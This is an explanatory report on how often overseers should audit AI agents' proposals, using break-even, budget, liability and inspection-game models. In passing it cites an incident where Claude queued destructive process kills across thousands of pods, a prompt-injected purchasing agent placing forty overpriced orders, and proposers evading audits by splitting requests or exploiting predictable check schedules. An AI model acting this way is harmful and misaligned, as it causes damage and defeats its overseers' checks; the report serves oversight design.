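# How Often to Check an AI System's Proposals When Checking Is Costly and Stakes Vary

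## The decision to check a proposal, and its terms

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop before some of these steps and ask a person for permission, usually giving a reason. The person can check the reason or approve the step without checking. Checking takes time, but approving without checking will sometimes let a bad step through. Decision theorists, economists and statisticians studied the same trade-off in audits and inspections long before AI agents existed, and many of their models apply to agents with some changes.

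A developer who manually approves each command from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, a habit that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that putting a person in charge of approvals does not make oversight reliable, partly because agents produce steps and outputs faster than anyone can carefully review them.

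Suppose a company lets an agent propose whole projects. The agent asks for $1,000 to rerun an advertising test, $50,000 to move customer records to a new supplier, and $5 million to refit a warehouse, each time with several pages of reasons. A hundred such requests arrive in a week, and the finance team has time to review ten. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocation as well as classification, because someone has to judge which actions are risky and decide where to direct limited human attention. Management researchers have an older term, span of control, for the number of workers one manager can manage well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply it to agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, asking how many one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate.

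### The quantities

The overseer is the person or organisation that decides whether to check a proposal and whether it goes ahead. A proposal is an action or project that an AI system asks to carry out, and its justification is the reasons and evidence that the system gives for it. A check is an examination of a justification that costs time or money and may reveal that the proposal is bad. Five quantities describe the overseer's position:

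- p, the audit rate: the probability that the overseer checks a given proposal.
- c, the check cost: what one check costs the overseer.
- L, the stake: the loss if a bad proposal goes ahead.
- q, the bad-proposal rate: the share of proposals that the overseer would reject if fully informed.
- d, the detection rate: the probability that a check reveals a bad proposal as bad.

The overseer sets p directly. It can influence the other four, for instance by buying better review tools, but they are mostly outside its control.

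Suppose 2% of 1,000 proposals are bad (q = 2%) and a check catches a bad proposal 80% of the time (d = 80%). If the overseer checks 250 proposals at random, it will examine about five of the 20 bad ones and catch four. About 16 bad proposals will go ahead, 15 because nobody checked them and one because the reviewer missed the problem.

An approval log alone does not give q or d, because a rejection rate combines several factors. Claude Code users reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans, which could be because the plans are worse, users read them more often, or faults are easier to spot in them.

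To measure d, an experimenter needs proposals known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Some testers who approved the command presumably read it and missed the danger, while others never read it, so the figure is closer to a refusal rate per prompt shown than per check carried out. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the result while arguing for an automated replacement for those prompts.

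In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), even people who read an agent's step-by-step account of its work overlooked small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster (a lower c in the notation above) and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed (about the same d).

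More often c and d rise together, because a more thorough check costs more and finds more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by making the cost of verification depend on the effort s that a worker puts into it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one of its example cost functions, s + s²/2, the first half of the effort costs 0.625 units and the second half costs 0.875, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. Fatigue adds a further cost, because each check uses up attention and leaves the reviewer with less for the next proposal.

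The stake needs the most care of the five, because it is easy to confuse with the project's budget. Tomašev and colleagues list the two as separate characteristics of a task. Cost is the expense of carrying the task out, and criticality is the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. The stake can be far larger than the budget. In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of software running on a cluster of machines) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors' worth of training jobs. Typing those commands costs almost nothing. The stake can also be smaller than the budget, since a $5 million refit that fails may leave behind $2 million of usable equipment. An overseer who sorts proposals by budget alone will therefore put some of them in the wrong order.

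### Before the action or after it

*The Lima Declaration* (1977), a statement of principles from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, distinguishes checks made before an action (pre-audit) from checks made afterwards (post-audit). A pre-audit can prevent damage, but it creates an excessive amount of work and somewhat blurs responsibility, presumably because an auditor who approved a payment in advance shares the blame for it. A post-audit comes too late to prevent the damage, but it leaves responsibility with the people who acted, may lead to compensation, and may keep the same breach from happening again. The declaration treats post-audit as indispensable for every national audit office, while the use of pre-audit depends on each country's circumstances.

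Checking an AI system's action after the fact is enough when the overseer can still undo the action once the check finds a fault, and when the money and effort needed to undo it are small compared with what is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an email and flagging a database entry as examples of reversible tasks. Sending the email to an outsider, deleting the database and executing a financial trade are irreversible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly advises organisations that use agents that automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but that people should still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, external or novel, or about which the system has low confidence.

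Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message) and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. This seems to favour checking after the fact, with some reservations. Claude itself labelled the calls. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, where restoring an old version is often easy. Each action also counts once in the sample, whatever its stakes, so the 0.8% could account for a large share of the total loss that agents could cause.

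Users seem to move away from advance approval as they gain experience. In the same data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions users did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest. That is plausible, but an interruption only helps if the user is watching at the right moment.

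An overseer can also use both kinds of check on one system, one after the other. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. According to the status update in the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.

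Prescriptions are an awkward case for the rule about undoing, because the later a check comes, the less of a mistake it can undo. A physician who finds a wrong renewal after a week can stop the rest of a 90-day supply, but the patient has already taken seven days of it. The agreement limits this problem partly by excluding controlled substances and changes of treatment, so the AI handles only requests where a week's delay in catching a mistake is unlikely to do great harm.

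### What a check is for

An overseer may check a proposal to stop it if it is bad, to discourage the proposer from making bad ones, or to find out how often proposals are bad. Each aim leads to a different rule for p.

A check can stop a bad proposal only if it happens before the action or while the action can still be undone. For each proposal, the overseer weighs the cost of the check against the loss it is expected to prevent.

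The expectation of a possible check can discourage bad proposals. A contractor who thinks the client may inspect the books has a reason not to pad the bill, even if the client never inspects them. The check can come after the action, as long as the proposer faces a penalty when the check finds a fault. Here p depends on what the proposer gains from a bad proposal that gets through and what it loses when a check exposes one. It also depends on commitment, the overseer's ability to bind itself to an audit rate in advance and keep to it. Discouragement does not work on a proposer that does not respond to checking, such as an agent that makes honest mistakes, learns nothing from the reviews, and so errs at the same rate however often it is checked.

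Measurement needs random checks, which the overseer chooses by lot with a known probability. Targeted checks, made because a proposal looks risky, will usually find more faults per hour of work, but they give a distorted picture of proposals in general. INTOSAI accepts that an audit can rarely cover everything and asks for samples large enough to judge the quality of financial management as a whole. For measurement, the number of checks usually matters more than the share of proposals they cover. Checks of real proposals reveal only the faults that reviewers notice, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. This count measures d, while random checks of real proposals mainly provide information about q.

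One check can serve more than one aim. When a Utah physician reviews a renewal before it goes out, the review can stop an error, and it also adds a case to the AI-physician agreement rates that Doctronic must report every month. An audit rate that suits one aim may still suit another badly. Reviewing 5–10% of renewals each month could give a fair estimate of how common errors are, but it would leave at least nine in ten of the wrong renewals unreviewed.

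### Three proposals

The table gives illustrative figures for three proposals, so that the models in later sections can be compared on the same cases.

| Proposal | Budget | Check cost (c) | Check cost as share of budget | Stake (L) | Bad-proposal rate (q) | Detection rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1,000 | $100 | 10% | $1,000 | 2% | 80% |
| Medium | $50,000 | $1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | 2% | 80% |
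| Large | $5 million | $20,000 | 0.4% | $5 million | 2% | 80% |

A bad project loses its whole budget and nothing more, and a check never leads the overseer to reject a good proposal. Check costs rise with the budget, but much more slowly. A hundred dollars might buy about an hour of a specialist's time, and $20,000 might buy a few weeks. The table can therefore assume a detection rate far above the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for people clicking through prompts.

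Several of these assumptions are more convenient than realistic, and later sections relax them. The 2% stays fixed here however often the overseer checks, but a proposer that responds to checking will change it. It is also the same for all three sizes, and the overseer knows it, though in practice someone has to estimate it from spot checks. The stake equals the budget only until later sections introduce irreversible harm and AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims that conflict with the overseer's. A check covers the whole justification at a fixed price, though an overseer could examine only part of it. Later sections also replace the 80% with catch rates that AI companies have measured. The assumption that good proposals always pass a check keeps the arithmetic short, but real reviewers sometimes turn down projects that would have gone well.

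## When a check is worth its cost

The simplest model assumes a proposer that does not respond to checking, so a check has to pay for itself by stopping bad proposals.

### The break-even rate

If the overseer approves a proposal unchecked, it expects to lose q·L. If it checks, it pays c and still expects to lose q·(1 − d)·L, because some bad proposals slip past the reviewer. Checking is cheaper when

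q·d·L > c

The left side is the expected loss the check prevents. Dividing both sides by d·L gives the break-even bad-proposal rate, c/(d·L). A check is worth making when q is above this rate.

| Proposal | Expected loss prevented (q·d·L) | Check cost (c) | Break-even rate | Check at q = 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $16 | $100 | 12.5% | No |
| Medium | $800 | $1,000 | 2.5% | No |
| Large | $80,000 | $20,000 | 0.5% | Yes |

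The medium proposal is a close call. If q rises to 3%, the check prevents $1,200 in expected losses, which is more than its $1,000 cost. A better reviewer would help less, since even a perfect check would only break even at q = 2%. Checking the small proposal would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $16, or about ten minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour.

The same rule appears in several fields. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) assumes a perfect reviewer. Under its version, an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to review when a review costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a reviewer who misses some errors, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits cases with different losses, review costs and reviewers. Of the three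 proposals, a company-wide instruction to check anything with more than a 2.5% chance of being bad would suit only the medium one. It would leave $5 million projects with a 2% chance of being bad unchecked, and waste money checking many $1,000 ones.

Decision analysts call the benefit of a check the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it, for a risk-neutral decision-maker, as the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million is not risk-neutral, and should usually be willing to pay more than $80,000 to check the large proposal.

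Information has value in this sense only if it can change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the action is already fixed, a check does not change its average expected loss, so checking only adds its own cost. If the company has signed the warehouse contract and cannot cancel it, a review won't save any of the $5 million, though it may still discourage the next bad proposal or add to the error statistics.

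### Delay, good proposals turned down, and refusing without a check

The basic rule leaves out two costs. A check delays the project, and a reviewer sometimes rejects a proposal that would have gone well. Let D be the average cost of the delay, f the probability that a check rejects a good proposal, and G what a good project would have earned. A check is then worthwhile when

q·d·L > c + D + (1 − q)·f·G

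Suppose a good warehouse refit would earn $500,000 and reviewers reject 5% of good proposals. Wrong rejections then cost an average of $24,500 per check, which brings the total cost to $44,500, still well below the $80,000 benefit. If the review also delays the refit and the delay costs $40,000, the total rises to $84,500 and the check is no longer worth its cost. The check on this large proposal looked safely worthwhile when its benefit was four times the cost of the review alone, but fairly ordinary figures for delay and mistaken rejections are enough to reverse that result.

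Overseers sometimes reject a good project because the justification for it is bad. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or an architect, who receives a recommendation from an AI and can pay to verify it. When the AI has hallucinated, its recommendation is random, so it is sometimes right by luck. An expert who discovers the hallucination discards the recommendation and may then pass up a course of action that would have worked. Similarly, an overseer who finds an invented figure in the case for a refit could reject a refit that is worth doing.

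The overseer can also refuse a proposal without checking it. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that remembers a delivery address from sixty days ago. The agent should send a parcel of routine documents without confirming the address, because confirming it would be more trouble than a likely mistake. It should confirm the address before sending a valuable item. If the check is imperfect and the stakes keep rising, even a reassuring result eventually leaves too much risk, and the agent should decline without checking.

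The large proposal can illustrate this last case. Passing a check lowers the chance that it is bad from 2% to about 0.4%. With $5 million at stake, the remaining expected loss is about $20,000, far less than the $500,000 gain. If a bad refit could cause $500 million of damage, the remaining expected loss would be about $2 million, which is more than the gain. The overseer should then refuse the proposal without paying $20,000 for the check, because even a pass would not justify approval.

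Wang and colleagues built a gate for agents' actions that chooses among proceeding, verifying and declining in this way. On a benchmark of simulated tool use, it used about a third less verification than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. The tradeoff for this safety was that the gate allowed only 44% of the proposed actions to proceed.

### Why the overseer never needs a lottery

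If the overseer checks a proposal with probability p, its expected cost in the basic model is

q·L + p·(c − q·d·L)

The expected cost is linear in p, the probability of a check, so either never checking or always checking minimizes it. For the large proposal, the cost falls from $100,000 with no check to $40,000 with a certain one, and checking half the time costs $70,000. For the medium proposal, it rises from $1,000 with no check to $1,200 with a certain one. Checking at random does as well as the better of these two options only when q is exactly at the break-even rate, where every value of p gives the same cost. Random checks become useful when the proposer reacts to the probability of a check, or when the overseer needs to estimate q.

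W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked on quality in manufacturing, reached the same conclusion about parts from suppliers. His all-or-none rule compares the share of defective parts with a tipping point, which Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share is above the tipping point and none if it is below. The tipping point is the break-even rate with d set to 100%.

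Deming's rule relies on conditions that AI proposals may not meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that the rule assumes the factory tests every finished product, a defective part always makes the product fail, and replacement parts are available. A bad part therefore costs one repair. Most business projects get no final test before they can do damage, so L is harder to estimate and can be much larger than the cost of fixing the mistake.

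AI reviewers seem to follow the all-or-nothing pattern when the prompt supplies the numbers they need. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 600, so a full check, at 27 minutes, was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. In 96% of 120 reviews, the model looked up either nothing or everything. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the stated error rate was 2%, every line in about half of them at 5%, and every line in all of them from 10% upwards. This is good evidence that a model can apply the rule, though the prompt supplied c, L and q, which an overseer would normally have to work out.

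### When reviewers are short of time

An overseer with a fixed review budget has to compare proposals instead of judging each one separately. The natural way to rank them is by loss prevented per dollar of checking, q·d·L/c, which is 0.16 for the small proposal, 0.8 for the medium and 4 for the large.

Suppose a week brings one large proposal and thirty medium ones, all with q = 3%, and the company has $20,000 to spend on reviews. The ratio is 6 for the large proposal and 1.2 for the medium ones, so the large one takes the whole budget. The thirty medium proposals go ahead unchecked, although a check on each would be worth its cost. Another $1,000 of review time would prevent $1,200 of losses, so an extra dollar of review is worth $1.20. Economists call this value the shadow price of the budget. The company gains by buying more review time as long as the shadow price is above one dollar.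 Here, it could check all thirty medium proposals for another $30,000 and prevent $36,000 of losses.

Ranking by ratio can go wrong when checks are large and indivisible. If a small proposal with a 90% chance of being bad joins the queue, its ratio of 7.2 puts it at the top of the list, and checking it uses $100. The remaining $19,900 cannot pay for the large check, so the company prevents $720 of losses instead of $120,000. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, note that finding the best selection exactly is a knapsack problem, the mathematical puzzle of packing the most value into a limited space. When the queue has only a few expensive checks, an overseer can compare the possible combinations.

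Park and colleagues compared two ways of ranking answers for review. They used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. One ranking used only the estimated risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and by its impact. Both caught almost the same number of wrong answers, but the second caught about 102 that could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with 43 for the first. The second also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, since these tended to be harder to repair. Repair should matter less when overseeing proposals, because the overseer can reject a bad project without fixing it, so d is the better measure of what a check can achieve there.

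*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) found a similar result when it ranked cases by how much a human reader's response was likely to improve the decision. In a setting where the response could often change the action, this ranking beat one that ignored what the reader might add, at every review budget from 5% to 50% of cases. It had no systematic advantage in a control setting where the response could rarely change the action.

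The shadow price of reviewer time also rises as the queue gets longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts while other work waits. They find that the team should check a draft when its chance of error exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the shadow price, which includes the delay to everything else in the queue, κ is the rate at which review time removes the remaining risk, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The formula has the same structure as c/(d·L).

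In their numerical example, the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9% when risky drafts become more common. Reviewers would check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the quieter period but not in the busier one. This is the best they can do with limited hours, but it is still bad for the organisation, which gets the least scrutiny per risky draft when it has the most of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more code. An overseer that plans to run more agents should budget for more reviewers at the same time, or knowingly accept a higher threshold.

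### When unreviewed errors spread

The straight line in the basic model holds only if each bad proposal does the same damage regardless of what else goes unchecked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails. A purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains an instruction to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A check on any of the early orders could have prevented the later ones.

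Their model lets a be the share of actions that go unreviewed, so a = 1 − p. Each review costs c, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading. The harm per unreviewed action grows with a, at a speed set by β. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

With β = 0 this is a straight line again, and the overseer reviews everything if h > c and nothing if h < c. With β above zero the harm term curves upwards. Setting the slope, −c + h + 2βha, to zero gives the cheapest share of unreviewed actions:

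a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

The formula gives a share strictly between 0 and 1 when c/(1 + 2β) < h < c. The overseer should review nothing if h is below this range and everything if h is at least c.

The book works through examples with β = 1.5, so errors do two and a half times as much harm when nothing is reviewed. When the harm equals a third of the review cost, the formula gives an optimal unreviewed share of 0.67, so the overseer should review a third of actions. The book prints 0.78, or about a fifth of actions reviewed, which would be right if the harm were 30% of the review cost. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, the optimum is 0.08, as printed, and the overseer should review about 92% of actions.

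These results apply to the three proposals if h is the loss that a check would prevent, q·d·L. The ratio h/c is then 0.16 for the small proposal, 0.8 for the medium one and 4 for the large one. With β = 1.5, small proposals still get no checks because their ratio is below the lower limit of 0.25, and large ones are always checked. The optimal share of medium proposals to check rises from zero in the basic model to 92%. The average cost per medium proposal is $2,000 with no checks, $1,000 with a check on every one, and $992 at the optimum. A company that believed in this model could reasonably check every medium proposal, since skipping 8% of them would save an average of only $8 per proposal.

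It is less clear whether to trust the model. Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated its parameters, and the answer for the medium proposal depends heavily on β. A mistake seems likely to spread when a purchasing agent repeats it, but less likely to spread across thirty unrelated projects. The model also treats all actions within a class as identical, so it gives the share of actions to review but not which ones.

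### When the reviewer bears only part of the loss

The rule q·d·L > c gives the best decision for someone who bears both the full loss and the cost of the check. A reviewer often bears much less than the full loss. If the reviewer's share is λ, checking is worth the effort for them only when q·d·λ·L > c, and the private break-even rate rises to c/(d·λ·L).

With λ = 10%, the break-even rate for the large proposal rises from 0.5% to 5%. At q = 2%, the reviewer would gain $8,000 from a check that costs $20,000, and so would skip it, although it would save the company a net $60,000. The reviewer would still skip it at any λ below 25%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow code review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. An employer can hold the reviewer more responsible for missed faults,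 or lower the reviewer's own cost of checking, for instance by setting aside paid hours for reviews so that a careful check doesn't take time from other work.

Liability law sets λ when third parties bear the loss. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a risky action based on a bad recommendation harms a third party and damages the expert's reputation. If the law makes the expert pay for the harm, the expert checks exactly as much as is best for society. But the AI's developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy, because it pays nothing when the AI is wrong and buyers cannot see how accurate the system is.

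Making the developer liable restores that reason but usually leads to too little checking. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is 20 and the expert's reputational loss is 4, so an expert who can pass the harm on to the developer bears only a sixth of the total and follows every favourable recommendation without checking.

Developer liability can also produce too much checking. When the AI is not very accurate, an expert who must pay for the harm ignores its advice and takes the safe option without checking. If the developer bears most of the loss, an expert who still worries about reputation may instead take the risky option after checking the advice.

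Another option is to make experts liable unless they have checked. This leads to more checking than is worthwhile, because a check now protects the expert from lawsuits as well as providing information. For low-risk actions, experts may check purely to shift the blame, and they are more tempted to do so when the check is poor, because it is less likely to find a problem. A regulator that records only whether experts checked could therefore end up with many checks that find very little.

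The law can also split liability for the harm between the expert and the developer. Shifting liability toward the expert improves the decision to check but makes the AI less accurate. De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability becomes the better regime once the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile under either rule. If buyers could observe accuracy, this trade-off would disappear. Developers could charge more for a better system, so they would still have a reason to improve accuracy even if the expert bore all the liability.

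### What if the overseer has q wrong?

All of these rules need a value for q, which the overseer seldom knows, and a wrong value can matter a lot. In one part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the reviewing model was told 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the model knew the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Trusting the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later damage, using the time values in the prompt. A warning to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

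For a high-stakes proposal, skipping a needed check is far worse than making an unnecessary one. An unnecessary check on the large proposal costs at most $20,000. If the overseer skips the check because it believes q is 0.4% when the true rate is 2%, it loses an average of $60,000 per proposal, and more if the true rate is higher. Lijo finds a similar imbalance in a model where workers choose how long to search for errors. When an error takes five minutes to find on average, and errors are common enough to be worth looking for, a worker who trusts the AI ten times too much loses 33.5 minutes per task, compared with about seven minutes for one who trusts it ten times too little. An overseer who is unsure about q should therefore lean towards checking when the stake is large compared with the cost of a check.

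The probability that a proposal is bad, q, may also change. At q = 2%, the company in the basic model would check every $5 million proposal and no $50,000 ones. A proposer that noticed this could start sending bad projects at $50,000, or split a large request into smaller ones. The 2% estimate that justified leaving small proposals unchecked would then no longer be accurate.

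## How often to check a proposer that responds to checking

If a company never reviews $1,000 requests, as the break-even rule recommends, a proposer that gains from bad projects could make every one of them bad. The company's expected loss per request would then rise from $20 to $1,000. To prevent this, the company needs to review requests often enough that the proposer expects to lose by submitting a bad project.

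The economist Gary Becker set out the underlying idea in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). As Agarwal, Lin and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Becker's rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. A state can therefore reduce crime by raising either the probability or the severity, without making anyone more honest.

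### The deterrent rate

Let g be what the proposer gains from a bad proposal that gets through, and F what it loses when a check exposes one. Both are in the proposer's own units, which could be money, points in a training run or anything else that shapes its behaviour, so they are not comparable with the dollar figures for c and L. A check takes place with probability p and exposes a bad proposal with probability d. The proposer therefore loses F with probability p·d and otherwise gains g. A bad proposal stops paying when

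p·d·F ≥ (1 − p·d)·g

Solving for p gives the deterrent rate, the lowest audit rate at which a bad proposal no longer pays:

p = g/(d·(g + F))

The table applies this to the three proposals, with illustrative gains and a penalty of 20 in each case.

| Proposal | Gain (g) | Penalty (F) | Deterrent rate | Average cost of checks per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 20 | 6% | $6 |
| Medium | 5 | 20 | 25% | $250 |
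| Large | 50 | 20 | 89% | $17,900 |

In the formula, the amount of checking needed for deterrence depends only on the proposer's payoffs and the quality of the check. The stake L and the check cost c determine whether deterrence is worthwhile.

The deterrent rate rises with size in this table only because the penalty has a cap. The rate depends on the ratio of F to g. If the penalty were always 20 times the gain, a 6% audit rate would deter all three kinds of bad proposal. With F fixed at 20, the deterrent rate climbs as the gain grows, and it passes 100% when g/(g + F) is greater than d, which here means a gain above 80. A proposer that stands to gain 100 would still come out 4 points ahead on average from a bad proposal that the overseer was certain to check, because one check in five misses the fault. More checks of the same kind can't help at that point, so the overseer needs a better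 check, a larger penalty or some way to reduce the gain.

Becker's argument seems to support huge penalties and very few checks. With a penalty of 2,000, the company could deter bad medium proposals by checking about one in 320, at a cost of roughly $3 per proposal. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who fake credentials to pass an automated screen. It finds that the chance of detection and the penalty affect behaviour only through their product, but that combinations with the same product are not equally good for everyone involved.

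One reason is that harsh penalties also harm the overseer. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) study organisations such as hospitals that look for staff who open confidential records without permission. Their auditor chooses random audit rates and a level of punishment. A severe punishment policy harms the organisation even if nobody breaks the rules, because it makes the workplace fearful and requires spare staff in case someone is suspended. A proposer that faces ruin for any fault a reviewer finds, including an honest mistake, may also stop proposing anything risky, even projects that would have gone well.

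The deterrent rate also depends on how much more effort an honest justification takes than a misleading one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) includes this effort in a model of a trader who reports to a risk manager. If producing an honest justification lowers the proposer's payoff by k more than producing a misleading one, the model's payoffs imply a rate of (g + k)/(d·(g + F)). (The paper prints its condition with the sign of this difference reversed.) For the medium proposal, a k of 1 raises the deterrent rate from 25% to 30%. An overseer who demands pages of evidence with every request may therefore need to check more often, if evidence is easier to invent than to gather.

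### Keeping to the announced rate

Suppose the company checks a quarter of medium proposals and the proposer stops sending bad ones. Each $1,000 check now finds nothing, so a manager who looks at the results will want to cancel the programme. If the checks stop, the proposer gains from sending bad proposals and soon resumes, which makes checking worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game, and researchers have applied it to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The inspector prefers to inspect only if the other side is breaking the rules, and the other side prefers to break them only if the inspector does not inspect. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would do better by switching. In the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both act at random.

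Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent, so it depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. The proposer is indifferent when the audit rate equals the deterrent rate, and the overseer is indifferent when the share of bad proposals equals the break-even rate, c/(d·L). *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which the crime rate settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a successful detection.

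An overseer that can commit to an audit rate can do better by setting it slightly above the deterrent rate and continuing to check even when the checks find nothing.

| Proposal | Audit rate (both cases) | Bad proposals without commitment | Expected cost without commitment | Expected cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% | 12.5% | $125 | $6 |
| Medium | 25% | 2.5% | $1,250 | $250 |
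| Large | 89% | 0.5% | $25,000 | $17,900 |

The cost without commitment is c/d, because an overseer who is indifferent about checking expects to lose as much as one who never checks, which is q·L, and q has settled at c/(d·L). The cost with commitment is just p·c, since no bad proposals remain. In both cases the company checks a quarter of medium proposals and spends an average of $250 on each. Without commitment, it also loses an average of $1,000 per proposal to bad projects that get through. Von Stengel finds the same pattern in a game with many rounds. An inspector who can commit uses the same random schedule as one who cannot, but the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

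Commitment saves 95% of the cost for small proposals but only 29% for large ones. Large proposals need checking so often that the company could skip the random selection and review all of them for $20,000 each, about $2,100 more per proposal than checking at the deterrent rate.

Without commitment, a higher penalty makes the company check less often but doesn't reduce the share of bad proposals. If the company doubles F to 40, the deterrent rate for medium proposals falls from 25% to 14%. The share of bad proposals stays at 2.5%, because F does not appear in c/(d·L). The company spends $111 less per proposal on checks but loses $111 more to bad projects. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990), and it is often called the penalty paradox. Cheaper checks do help. If a medium check cost $500, the share of bad proposals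 would settle at 1.25% and the expected cost would halve. With commitment, doubling the penalty cuts the company's cost from $250 to $139.

A company can make its commitment credible by setting aside the review budget in advance, having software choose at random which proposals to check, and requiring a senior manager's signature to skip a check. The proposer also has to believe that the checks take place. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm is unsure whether its inspector has the capacity to carry out audits. After a long enough period without any, the firm expects few audits even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. An audit that finds nothing still shows the firm that the inspector can carry out audits. An overseer should therefore tell the proposer about checks that found nothing.

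Real proposers probably respond to incentives and also make honest mistakes. If 2% of proposals are bad by accident, the checks that deter deliberate bad proposals will also catch some of the accidental ones. Catching these prevents losses equal to about a sixth of the cost of checking small proposals and four-fifths of the cost of checking medium ones, so the net cost of deterrence is about $5 per small proposal and $50 per medium one. The company would check every large proposal anyway under the break-even rule.

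### Why the proposer must not know which proposals face a check

An audit rate of 25% deters bad medium proposals only if each one has a 25% chance of being checked. If the finance team reviews every fourth request, a proposer that notices the pattern will put its bad projects in the other three. It can exploit rules based on request size in a similar way. The overseer can safely announce the rate as long as it waits until a proposal arrives before randomly deciding whether to check it.

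A fixed number of checks causes problems even when the overseer picks their timing at random. In a version of von Stengel's game, there are two weeks, one inspection and one possible violation. The penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful violation, and an inspection always detects a violation in the week it takes place. The inspector should visit in the first week with probability one-third, and otherwise in the second. A violation in the first week then succeeds two times in three, so its average gain is one-third of the gain from a successful violation. Waiting has the same average gain, because there is a one-third chance that the inspector uses the only visit in the first week and leaves the second unchecked.

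The finance team that can review ten of a hundred weekly requests has the same problem. If the proposer can count the reviews, it can tell after the tenth that the rest of that week's requests won't be reviewed. The team can avoid this by deciding at random whether to check each proposal, independently and with the same probability each time, but its workload will then be uneven. With 40 medium proposals a week and a 25% rate, the team would do 10 checks a week on average, and between 7 and 13 in about four weeks out of five.

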